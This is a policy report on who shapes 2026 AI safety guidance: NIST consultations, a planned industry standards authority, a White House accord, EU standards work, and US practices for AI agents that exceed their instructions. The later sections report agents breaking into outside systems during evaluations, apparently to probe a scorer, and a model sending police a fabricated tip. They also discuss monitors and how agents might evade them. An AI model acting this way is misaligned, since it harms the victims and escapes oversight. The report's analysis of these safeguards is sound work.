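NIST's descriptions of the participants don't mention civil society. NIST opened the spring sessions to the public but encouraged leaders from industry, academia and government to attend. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the same three sources of input for the January event. By contrast, MeriTalk lists civil society among the participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents. Some rights groups may well have commented on the Profile anyway,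 but NIST doesn't seem to have sought their input.

### Consultation compared with a drafting group

Public consultation has the big advantage of being open to anyone. Rival civil society groups could all comment on the Profile, whereas someone would have had to choose among them to fill a seat in a drafting group. An organisation that NIST had never heard of could send in a correction, and NIST could use it if it was right.

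Consultation also leaves a written record. A journalist can request the comments on the Profile and check whether a company's private position matches its public one. Because NIST alone decides the wording, it can't blame a bad sentence on a compromise among the participants, so critics know whom to hold responsible, even if they have no legal way to force a change.

The main drawback is that most people comment after the agency has made the important choices. In its concept paper for the Profile, NIST proposed to build on its Cybersecurity Framework and to cover AI systems' security, AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence. The preliminary draft kept that plan. A group that wanted the Profile to cover harm to the public from AI that works as its operator intended would have needed to object in early 2025, before there was a draft. NIST did invite comments then, so groups could take part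 early, but small organisations often don't notice a project until a draft appears.

Taking part throughout also takes a lot of time. By May 2026, a diligent participant would have attended two workshops and six working sessions and read a draft of nearly 100 pages, with a comment period that ran over Christmas. The rules treat all participants the same, but a large company can assign this work to its compliance staff, while a rights group with one technology specialist probably can't do all of it.

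People who submit written comments also don't reply to one another. Those who wanted AI bills of materials in the Profile and those who thought the standards too immature could each write to NIST without learning what would satisfy the other side. In a drafting group, they might have found a compromise, such as a short optional list. NIST's working sessions gave them some chance to talk, but NIST chose the topics and wrote the options. A public body can also combine written comments with a drafting group, as with the European code of practice, which had comment rounds alongside its drafting.

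Consultation works worst when the guidance depends on facts that companies keep secret. A developer whose agent has escaped its controls has little reason to describe the incident in a comment that NIST may have to release. The Freedom of Information Act protects some confidential business information, but a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on that. The working sessions were not private either, since NIST allowed journalists to attend and asked only that they identify themselves.

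## Standards and guidance written without civil society

Companies talk more freely about their failures in private. A developer might well describe an AI agent that escaped its controls to competitors with the same problem, or to an official who promises confidentiality. Companies therefore write some safety texts for themselves and agree on others with a government. Formal standards bodies admit civil society, but taking part takes so much staff time that people from business hold more than half the seats on the main European AI committee.

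### Companies writing for themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members, though the founders said at the start that they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design.

The Decoder reported that the Forum's first executive director, Chris Meserole, had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The four founders and some philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for safety research, partly for independent researchers. The funding doesn't give outsiders a say in what the Forum publishes. The Forum's first working-group paper was about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Forum's papers aren't government guidance,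 but an agency that needs a definition of red teaming might well borrow one that developers already use.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, described it as a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

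On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were going ahead with the plan without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) repeated the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and noted that her outlet had not verified it. The group's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

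The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. If that's right, officials may later start from those standards, in which case civil society would first see the text after the companies had made most of the important choices.

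None of the three companies appears to have confirmed reports that the authority launched in early October 2026, and it is safer to treat it as a plan. Nobody has announced a board, a charter or rules on membership. The names under discussion in September for chief executive, chair and science adviser included:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
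- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist
- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's AI centre.

The companies had approached Krishnan about the top job and contacted Prabhakar, but they hadn't formally approached everyone on the list, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Barnes would bring experience from civil society, but the companies would be choosing her as a science adviser for her expertise, and METR would gain no power over the wording. None of the reported candidates comes from a consumer group, a rights group or a union.

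Much of the authority's planned work would overlap with government guidance. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and spell out what the companies' existing safety promises require in practice. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Stan notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers.

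The comparison with FINRA makes the plan, as it now stands, look better than it is. A US brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comment. FINRA's by-laws also require "public" governors, who have no significant ties to the brokerage business, to outnumber industry governors on its board. Public governors are often executives or former officials, so they aren't quite civil society, but the industry governors can't outvote them. An AI authority with voluntary membership, no federal supervisor and a board chosen by its members would have little in common with FINRA except the way it is funded.

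### Agreements between government and companies

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text runs to about a page, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

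- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

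The Accord meets the definition of government safety guidance because the president endorsed it and it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism.

It is unclear who wrote the Accord, even from the signatures. The Accord would have been worthless without the companies' agreement, so each company could presumably have demanded different wording by threatening not to sign. No civil society organisation signed, and none could have made a comparable threat. Zuckerberg and Huang both accepted the Accord after opposing a new regulator, which suggests that it required little that they objected to.

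Most of the Accord's substance is still to come. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced afterwards.

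| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

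Under this timetable, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards. That isn't unreasonable, since an auditor needs time to prepare, but the companies apparently set the standards they will be audited against. Even a rigorous, fully independent auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a weak standard. Outsiders who want better audits therefore have reason to ask for a say in the minimum standards, but the White House announced no such role for them.

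Public interest groups do have an opening in the "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It is apparently the same task force that met the companies in December. It is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes the report due by 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' minimum standards are due. Officials could pass on what they hear from rights groups before the standards are due, but a group that waits for the report will be commenting on standards that already exist.

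The companies' promises might have some legal weight even without an enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never commissions one would risk FTC action. But the FTC would need a promise specific enough to break, which gives companies a reason to keep their minimum standards vague. Trump didn't seem to have this route in mind. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not, as Duball points out, the FTC.

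In August 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* on a new US process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it. Outsiders can read the Accord, but many details of this process remain confidential. It may be connected to Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

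Secrecy is justified here because a published account of how a model could break into a hospital's network would help attackers. But officials could keep the attack secret and still publish who took part, what topics they covered and which general practices they agreed on. Without that information, outsiders can't tell who set the scope or wrote the guidance. A safety non-profit can't point out that a risk is missing from a list it hasn't seen, and if the measures fail, it will be hard to establish whether anyone objected.

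CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 after a closed drafting process. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and what CISA does with that information. CISA developed it partly through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through their response to an invented incident. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco. About 150 AI specialists from US agencies, companies and foreign governments contributed.

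An exercise can reveal problems that a written comment won't. A security manager may not realise that she doesn't know whom to call about a tampered model until somebody asks her to make the call. But participants tend to find the problems they would face themselves. People who run AI systems will ask when to tell CISA, while a patient advocate might ask when to tell the patients whose records leaked. Leaving out the patient advocate probably did little harm to a text on sharing technical information between security teams. Inviting only the same participants would be a worse choice for guidance on how much risk a model may pose before a company has to withdraw it. CISA also appears to have kept control of the wording, so the companies' role was closer to intensive consultation than to co-writing.

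### Formal standards bodies

Civil society has a right to take part in European standards work, and the standards carry more legal weight than the Accord. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The European Commission asked for standards to support the EU's AI Act, mainly its rules on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. The people who decide what the standard counts as adequate testing therefore largely decide what the law requires in practice.

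An expert normally joins JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. Some national bodies charge for this, but the time required is the larger burden, since a standard can take years of meetings and several rounds of comments. A large company can pay someone to do this work nearly full time. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society.

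The Observatory has a clear position on the issue, and its figures are only a rough guide to influence. They don't show who attends regularly or who drafts. National delegations vote on the finished standard, so having many company employees in the working groups doesn't translate directly into votes. A broad definition of civil society would also include academics, which would raise the 9 percent. Still, most of the wording takes shape in the working groups, well before any vote, and having several times as many people helps most there.

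EU law tries to compensate for this by giving European organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests a right to take part in standards work, along with some public funding. They can attend and comment but can't vote on the final text. The right alone doesn't make them co-writers as this report uses the term.

A civil society organisation can go further by supplying an editor. James Gealy of SaferAI co-edits JTC 21's standard on AI risk management, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also edits an international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming language models. SaferAI is a safety non-profit that also had a writer on the *International AI Safety Report*. Editors are supposed to write down what the group agrees and can't just insert their own views. But they propose the wording that the others react to,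 and they probably have more influence over the details than most people with a vote.

So it is wrong to call JTC 21 an industry body. Gealy's career also suggests why there aren't more editors like him. He spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, where he learned to manage risk and write technical procedures. A trade union worried about software used in hiring would struggle to find someone with that background, and might not want to spend its one technical salary on that person.

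JTC 21's delays have also reduced opportunities to comment. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline, and that October CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts and let standards skip a final vote if they had enough support in an earlier one. The hurry is understandable because businesses and regulators both need the standards, but organisations that couldn't attend the meetings lose a chance to influence them whenever a round of comments is dropped.

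In the United States, NIST hopes to bring more people into writing standards with what it calls zero drafts. NIST describes these as preliminary, "stakeholder-driven" drafts of standards that are as thorough as possible. It gathers suggestions, writes a draft, revises it in response to comments and submits it to a standards body in the process led by the private sector. The body's members can use the draft as a starting point and change whatever they like. A task group in NIST's consortium is working on a zero draft about testing, which should help people determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.

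Zero drafts let a small organisation contribute to a standard at relatively low cost. A disability-rights group could suggest a sentence on testing speech software with people who stammer, and if NIST agreed, the sentence would be in the text when the committee first met. Anyone who disliked it would have to argue for removing it. But NIST decides whether to include the sentence, and the committee can delete it two years later at a meeting the group can't afford to attend. Once a standards body has published a text based on a zero draft, a researcher could fairly easily measure how much influence small groups had by tracing which sentences survived and who had asked for them.

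Work on a standard may also continue after it is published. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs an effort called Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check whether a product conforms. A standard might require "appropriate" testing, and the criteria would have to specify how many tests and of what kind. A consumer group that secured good wording in the standard could still lose most of its benefit when the criteria are written.

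### The case for industry drafting

Speed is the most obvious argument for letting companies draft standards and guidance. The Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, whereas NIST was still reviewing comments on its Cyber AI Profile more than a year and a half after publishing the concept paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Accord leaves for later the kind of detail the Profile provides. Industry is also not always quick. The companies hoped to launch their standards authority about half a year after Hassabis proposed it, before anyone had drafted a standard.

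A better argument is that developers have knowledge and equipment that nobody else has. Hassabis wrote that a standards body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract world-class technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders also doubt that the US government's AI centre has the resources for this work. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, without a regulator that the White House controls. These are good reasons to involve the companies' engineers and make the industry pay, but they don't justify excluding others, and Gadinis's emphasis on independence is a reason not to.

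Companies are also more likely to follow a text that they helped write. Meta, for instance, publicly committed to the Accord, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes common safety standards for the industry and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. At the signing, he described the Accord as "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. But companies can easily agree to a page of general principles. Their commitment will be tested when they have to agree on something specific, such as which results should delay a release, and Meta may then raise its objections again.

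Company texts can also be useful to people who had no part in writing them, but only if the companies publish them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards and identifies where they agree and differ. A regulator could use a comparison like this to find gaps in what companies have promised.

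### The "cartel" charge

The sharpest attack on the planned authority came on 13 September 2026, when Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but contested who should write them, who should take part in the work, and whose interests they would serve.

Rules can shut out competitors without naming them. Suppose the authority recommends a month of testing by a certified auditor before each release, and banks and insurers start asking for the certificate. OpenAI could easily absorb the cost, but a smaller developer might have to skip a release. A rule on reporting incidents would be especially hard on a developer that lets anyone download its model, because it often can't see what users do with the model. According to 李, some people in the industry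 have the same worry about the authority, especially for open-source developers.

Cohere sells models in competition with these companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument. He may still be right, but giving Cohere a seat would largely resolve his complaint as a competitor and leave consumer groups and unions no better off. A body with thirty AI companies might be much fairer to small developers than a body with three, and still write mild rules on the risks that all thirty impose on other people.

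None of the three companies seems to have replied to Gomez directly, but their plans and public statements suggest two answers. The first is that the authority would focus on the most capable models, which would spare most small developers at first. Meta and many open-source developers would not be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models passed a certain threshold. But the authority would set that threshold, so a competitor would have to trust its rivals not to lower it when that suited them.

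The other answer is that the companies asked for government involvement and didn't get it. They wanted federal oversight of the new body, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulator. This is decent evidence against the idea that they set out to escape supervision. It is weaker evidence against Gomez's main point, since large companies sometimes welcome regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford. (Whether regular meetings between competitors to agree on standards are legal is a separate matter. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.)

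Wider membership would not satisfy other critics. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the Accord was signed that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. On this view, a civil society seat on a voluntary body could even do damage if it made the arrangement look more independent than it was and reduced the pressure on legislators.

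The three companies could publish each draft standard, invite comments from anyone, and publicly explain why they rejected any of them. They could do this without waiting for Congress or the White House, and it would test how much of the criticism is about secrecy. Rights groups and smaller developers would still have no power over the wording, but they would know what the companies had turned down. Rules for brokers already go through a similar process, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission normally publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment before approving them.

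## The US key practices of October 2026 on AI agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The listed authors are NIST, through its AI centre (CAISSI), the NSA and CISA, and NIST credits members of its AI consortium with feedback. Developers and non-profits have both belonged to the consortium, so either could have influenced the wording, but there is little public evidence of what any member did.

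### The incidents behind the text

Between July and October, four developers disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, often on other people's systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. TechRadar's list of incidents also includes a malicious software package that ended up on 15 outside systems, one of them a security vendor's. In another incident on the list, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, which nobody noticed for 72 days.

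Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, its test machines had access to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

The practices also originated in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that NIST build AI incidents into existing guidance on incident response. NIST describes the practices as progress on that recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov. The recommendation concerned AI incidents in general, including attacks on AI systems, but the practices cover only incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training and evaluation. The agencies probably chose this narrower subject because of the summer's disclosures.

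### What the agencies ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has five stages.

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on agents<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
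| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Informing the public |

The first seven practices are mostly ways to limit what agents can reach, watch what they do and stop them quickly. They also include working with independent external auditors and evaluators, and starting or resuming a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. A single risk assessment can cover several runs, as Frances Green explains in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so a company that trains models constantly doesn't need a new one for each.

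The agencies define an incident broadly. An agent can cause one by breaching an implicit limit as well as an explicit one, and the action need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery and making financial transactions without authorisation. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

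But an incident also has to involve "significant" actions, a word the agencies don't define alongside their other terms. They ask each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. For now, developers can largely decide which events are serious enough to report.

In the ninth practice, the agencies ask for voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, beyond any the law requires, such as a report to CISA about a cybersecurity incident. They want these reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not just on which systems the agent compromised. METR's report on Hugging Face shows why that would be useful. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which a conventional breach report would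 probably leave out.

Neither centre regulates developers, so a company might be more candid with them than with an agency that could fine it. But the public will learn nothing from these reports unless a centre or the developer publishes something.

Accounts of the tenth practice, on informing the public, differ. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. This would be a new request, but developers would judge what is appropriate. Green describes the practice as sharing publicly when and where required, which would add almost nothing to existing law. The agencies are more specific about reports to the government, naming the recipients and describing the content.

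The difference between the two practices is poor evidence of who influenced the text. A developer worried about lawsuits would probably have asked for this combination, but the agencies also had a reason to want it, because companies might report less to CAISSI if they expected the press to cover what they reported.

### The organisations that agents break into

Neither Hugging Face nor any other organisation on TechRadar's list of victims was training or evaluating an agent when OpenAI's agents attacked it. They are therefore not part of the intended audience for the practices, although the agencies say the text may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

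A security executive who co-founded Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar, pointing out that victims often hear about an incident late. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached the Medicare portal, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. Under that policy, Australian officials would have had six days left to save the records of the breach, and the three companies would already have lost theirs.

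Under the eighth practice, developers should notify all victims, including those that were not the agent's final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. This would help victims a good deal, but Green mentions no deadline in her summary of the practice, and a victim whose logs expire after 90 days needs one. Developers should also revoke any credentials the agent obtained that are under the developer's control. Victims have to find and revoke the rest themselves.

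The critic's commercial interest is clearest in his remedies. He tells companies to manage each agent as an account with its own credentials, keep audit logs for longer and search their systems for anything an agent left behind. Companies like Mitiga sell help with this work. But his figures on late notification don't depend on that interest, and nobody needs to buy anything to benefit from a notification deadline.

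A narrow audience is partly defensible. Only a developer can preserve a model's checkpoints or replay an agent's actions, and adding advice for every possible victim would have taken longer. Organisations that use agents also had some guidance already. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes a document that intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allies released at the end of April, with advice on deploying agents step by step and keeping humans in charge of them. Green's description of the October text as the first government effort of its kind is therefore too strong. But the April guidance doesn't meet the needs of all victims either, because a victim like Hugging Face may never have deployed the agent that attacked it.

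Someone speaking for victims could have asked for a deadline while the agencies were drafting. Hugging Face would have been an obvious choice, since one of its staff had sat on a NIST panel about responsibility for AI agents two months before the attack.

### The workshop of May 2026

That panel was part of a workshop on 14 May, which drew more than 400 participants. NIST had promised that the results would inform its future guidelines. Most of the day was talks and panels, so other participants had their best chance to speak in an hour of breakout sessions near the end. If everyone had attended, each of the four sessions would have had about 100 people.

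NIST lists 18 speakers and panellists for the day. Five came from companies: Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Hugging Face and Zenity. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was listed, but Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they helped to found, was. Three came from non-profits without close ties to the US government: the AI Incident Database, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Partnership on AI. Large technology companies are members of both the Alliance and the Partnership, so the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm from AI, was probably the most independent of the three. The others came from universities, NIST, Japan's AI Safety Institute, and two organisations that work largely for the US government, MITRE and In-Q-Tel. Nobody on the list represented a rights group, a consumer group or a union.

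The choice of speakers seems to have favoured practical security advice. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon team that helps customers respond to incidents, told organisations to catalogue the accounts and keys their software uses, map where its data goes, and work out in advance what they could isolate without breaking production. Some talks had a wider scope. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, drew on its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents and separated deliberate attacks from unintentional failures such as unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error.

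The October text covers unauthorised actions by agents but not discrimination. A biased hiring system that works within its operator's limits does not cause an incident under the agencies' definition. This scope is reasonable for guidance on escaped agents, but it would have left a civil-rights group with little to comment on.

On 2 November, NIST published its findings from the workshop as Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*. Several recommendations that ExecutiveGov draws from the report resemble the practices the agencies had published two weeks earlier.

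| What came up at the workshop | What the October practices contain |
|---|---|
| Records of an AI system's reasoning, which ordinary security tools may miss | Monitoring of agents' reasoning and outputs, as well as the computers and networks they use |
| Containment based on what an agent has permission to do | Limits on access, and revocation of credentials that an agent obtained |
| Better preservation of evidence | Keeping model weights, checkpoints, logs and reasoning traces |
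| Practice exercises on agent failures | Drills and simulations |
| Consistent terms for classifying incidents | Definitions of an incident and a near-miss, with severity scoring left to each organisation for now |
| Stronger management of the accounts that agents use | Limits on access, but no separate monitoring of accounts and login tokens, according to TechRadar |

The resemblance is only weak evidence that the workshop shaped the text. Limiting access, preserving evidence and running drills are standard advice on security incidents, and NIST was giving it long before May. The agencies also drew on CAISSI's experience testing models. Monitoring an agent's reasoning is more specific to AI, but developers and evaluators were already doing it.

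The influence of written comments is also hard to trace. In January, NIST requested information on securing agents in a separate exercise. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, warned in its response that an agent able to navigate a complex organisation could also evade the organisation's monitoring. In October the agencies advised developers to test their own monitors by attacking them, and to assume that an agent's output might contain something designed to defeat the monitors. The non-profit may have influenced that advice, but the agencies could have got the same idea from the summer's incidents, and nothing public connects the comment to the practices.

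### The NIST consortium

NIST set up the consortium in early 2024, alongside the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, so that companies, universities and other organisations could help develop ways of measuring AI safety. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that federal laboratories use for joint research with outsiders. Membership grew from about 200 organisations to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

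In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, changed its scope and invited new members. These changes followed the AI Action Plan's recommendation that the consortium work on measurement that promotes AI development. Existing members kept their places but had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms. A safety non-profit that had joined for the consortium's original mission presumably had to either sign or leave.

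Applicants needed relevant technical capabilities, and NIST said it would admit them on a first-come, first-served basis. This makes it hard to accuse officials of favouritism, but it gives an advantage to organisations that watch for NIST's notices and can reply quickly, and it does nothing to balance the membership. If forty software companies applied in the first week and two consumer groups in the third, NIST would have no rule that let it prefer the consumer groups.

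According to FedScoop, the renamed consortium had six task groups, which covered testing AI systems, the science of measuring them, AI's risks and effects, bias and other shortcomings in generative tools, the cards that document AI systems, and security against chemical and biological threats. None covered agents. A rights group that joined in May would most naturally have chosen the groups on bias or on risks and effects, and might not have heard about work on agents elsewhere in the consortium.

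FedScoop's main criticism was that outsiders couldn't tell what the consortium had been doing. NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The complaint about the records is fair, but some of the consortium's work did reach the public. In an earlier post, NIST published a way of classifying agents' tools and thanked the consortium for helping to shape it. The classification sorts tools by whether an agent can only read or can also change things, and by whether it works in a trusted environment. An agent that researches the open web but can't change anything would be in a different category from one that controls a whole computer. NIST also invited anyone to comment on the classification. However, it thanked the consortium as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the ideas came from a developer, a university or a non-profit.

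### What Task Group 8 did

When NIST announced the key practices, it said that members of the consortium's Task Group 8 had contributed feedback. The group works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. The Vanguard USA and ExecutiveGov both reported the announcement, but neither names any developer or non-profit in the group. No member seems to have published its own account. Green belongs to a task force of the consortium, but she doesn't say which one or discuss the drafting in her article.

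"Feedback" suggests that members responded to something the agencies had already written, perhaps an outline or a full draft. The word doesn't indicate how many versions they saw, how long they had or what the agencies changed as a result. NIST could fairly have used it for anything from correcting a technical term to rewriting half a practice.

MeriTalk's article on Internal Report 8621 describes Task Group 8 as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long-horizon tasks. This is almost identical to the main audience for the practices. NIST apparently planned to consult the organisations that would have to follow the text, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a practice would work. Some of civil society would fit the description, including independent evaluators like METR, but consumer groups, unions and most victims would not.

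MeriTalk reports that NIST "plans to convene" Task Group 8 and that a separate document would offer voluntary principles for agents that act outside their intended task during training and evaluation. Both plans come from Internal Report 8621, which NIST published on 2 November. The timing is puzzling because NIST had released the key practices, and thanked the group for its help, more than two weeks earlier.

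The most likely explanation is that NIST wrote most of the report before October and didn't update it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the report, supports this because it lists "exploring new resources to support incident readiness among model developers" as future work, although the key practices are already such a resource. NIST might have meant additional documents, but the planned principles match the key practices so closely that a second text on the subject seems unlikely.

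If that is right, the group started work between May, when NIST announced only six task groups, and 16 October. The report uses "super intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence, a term that agencies adopted only in autumn, so somebody edited the text shortly before publication. If the group was still a plan at that point, its members had a few weeks at most to comment on the practices. But the editor might have changed only that term, in which case the group could have been working since the summer.

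The difference matters because a group with several months could have argued about the scope and the definition of an incident, while two or three weeks would probably have left time for little more than correcting details. NIST could settle the question by publishing the date of the group's first meeting.

### Who had power over the wording

The table applies the five questions about who shares in writing a text to the key practices.

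| Question | The agencies | Developers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The White House assigned the general subject, and the agencies seem to have narrowed it | Could raise topics at the May workshop | Could also raise topics there, but NIST's list of who should attend left out rights and consumer groups |
| Who holds the pen? | The three agencies, as named authors | No evidence that they did | No evidence that they did |
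| Who sees drafts, and when? | Presumably all three agencies saw every draft | Members of Task Group 8 probably saw something, but the companies and dates are unknown | The same, if the group had any non-profit members |
| Who can block, or demand reasons? | Presumably each agency, by refusing to put its name to the text | No known formal power, but they could refuse to follow the practices | No known formal power, and little to withhold |
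| Whose names appear as authors? | All three agencies | None | None |

On this evidence, the agencies consulted a selected group and wrote the text themselves. Evidence that they had agreed to publish only what Task Group 8 approved would change this conclusion. But the agencies would have had good reason to publicize such an agreement, because the developers' approval would make the text look more practical.

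Developers had some informal leverage. The practices are voluntary, as are the incident reports that the agencies hope to receive, and CAISSI depends on the companies for access to unreleased models. A developer that thought a practice unworkable could have told the agencies that it would ignore it. Some of the wording would suit developers, such as the advice to use disposable computing infrastructure "where possible", but an official who knew that companies' systems differ might have added those words unprompted. Other practices would be expensive or uncomfortable for developers, especially those on hiring external auditors and giving victims transcripts of what an agent did, so if developers tried to weaken the text, they probably didn't get everything they wanted.

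Non-profits could mainly offer knowledge. By August, METR had studied the Hugging Face attack closely enough to describe how the agents communicated and why they acted. The agencies therefore had good reason to ask for its views, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

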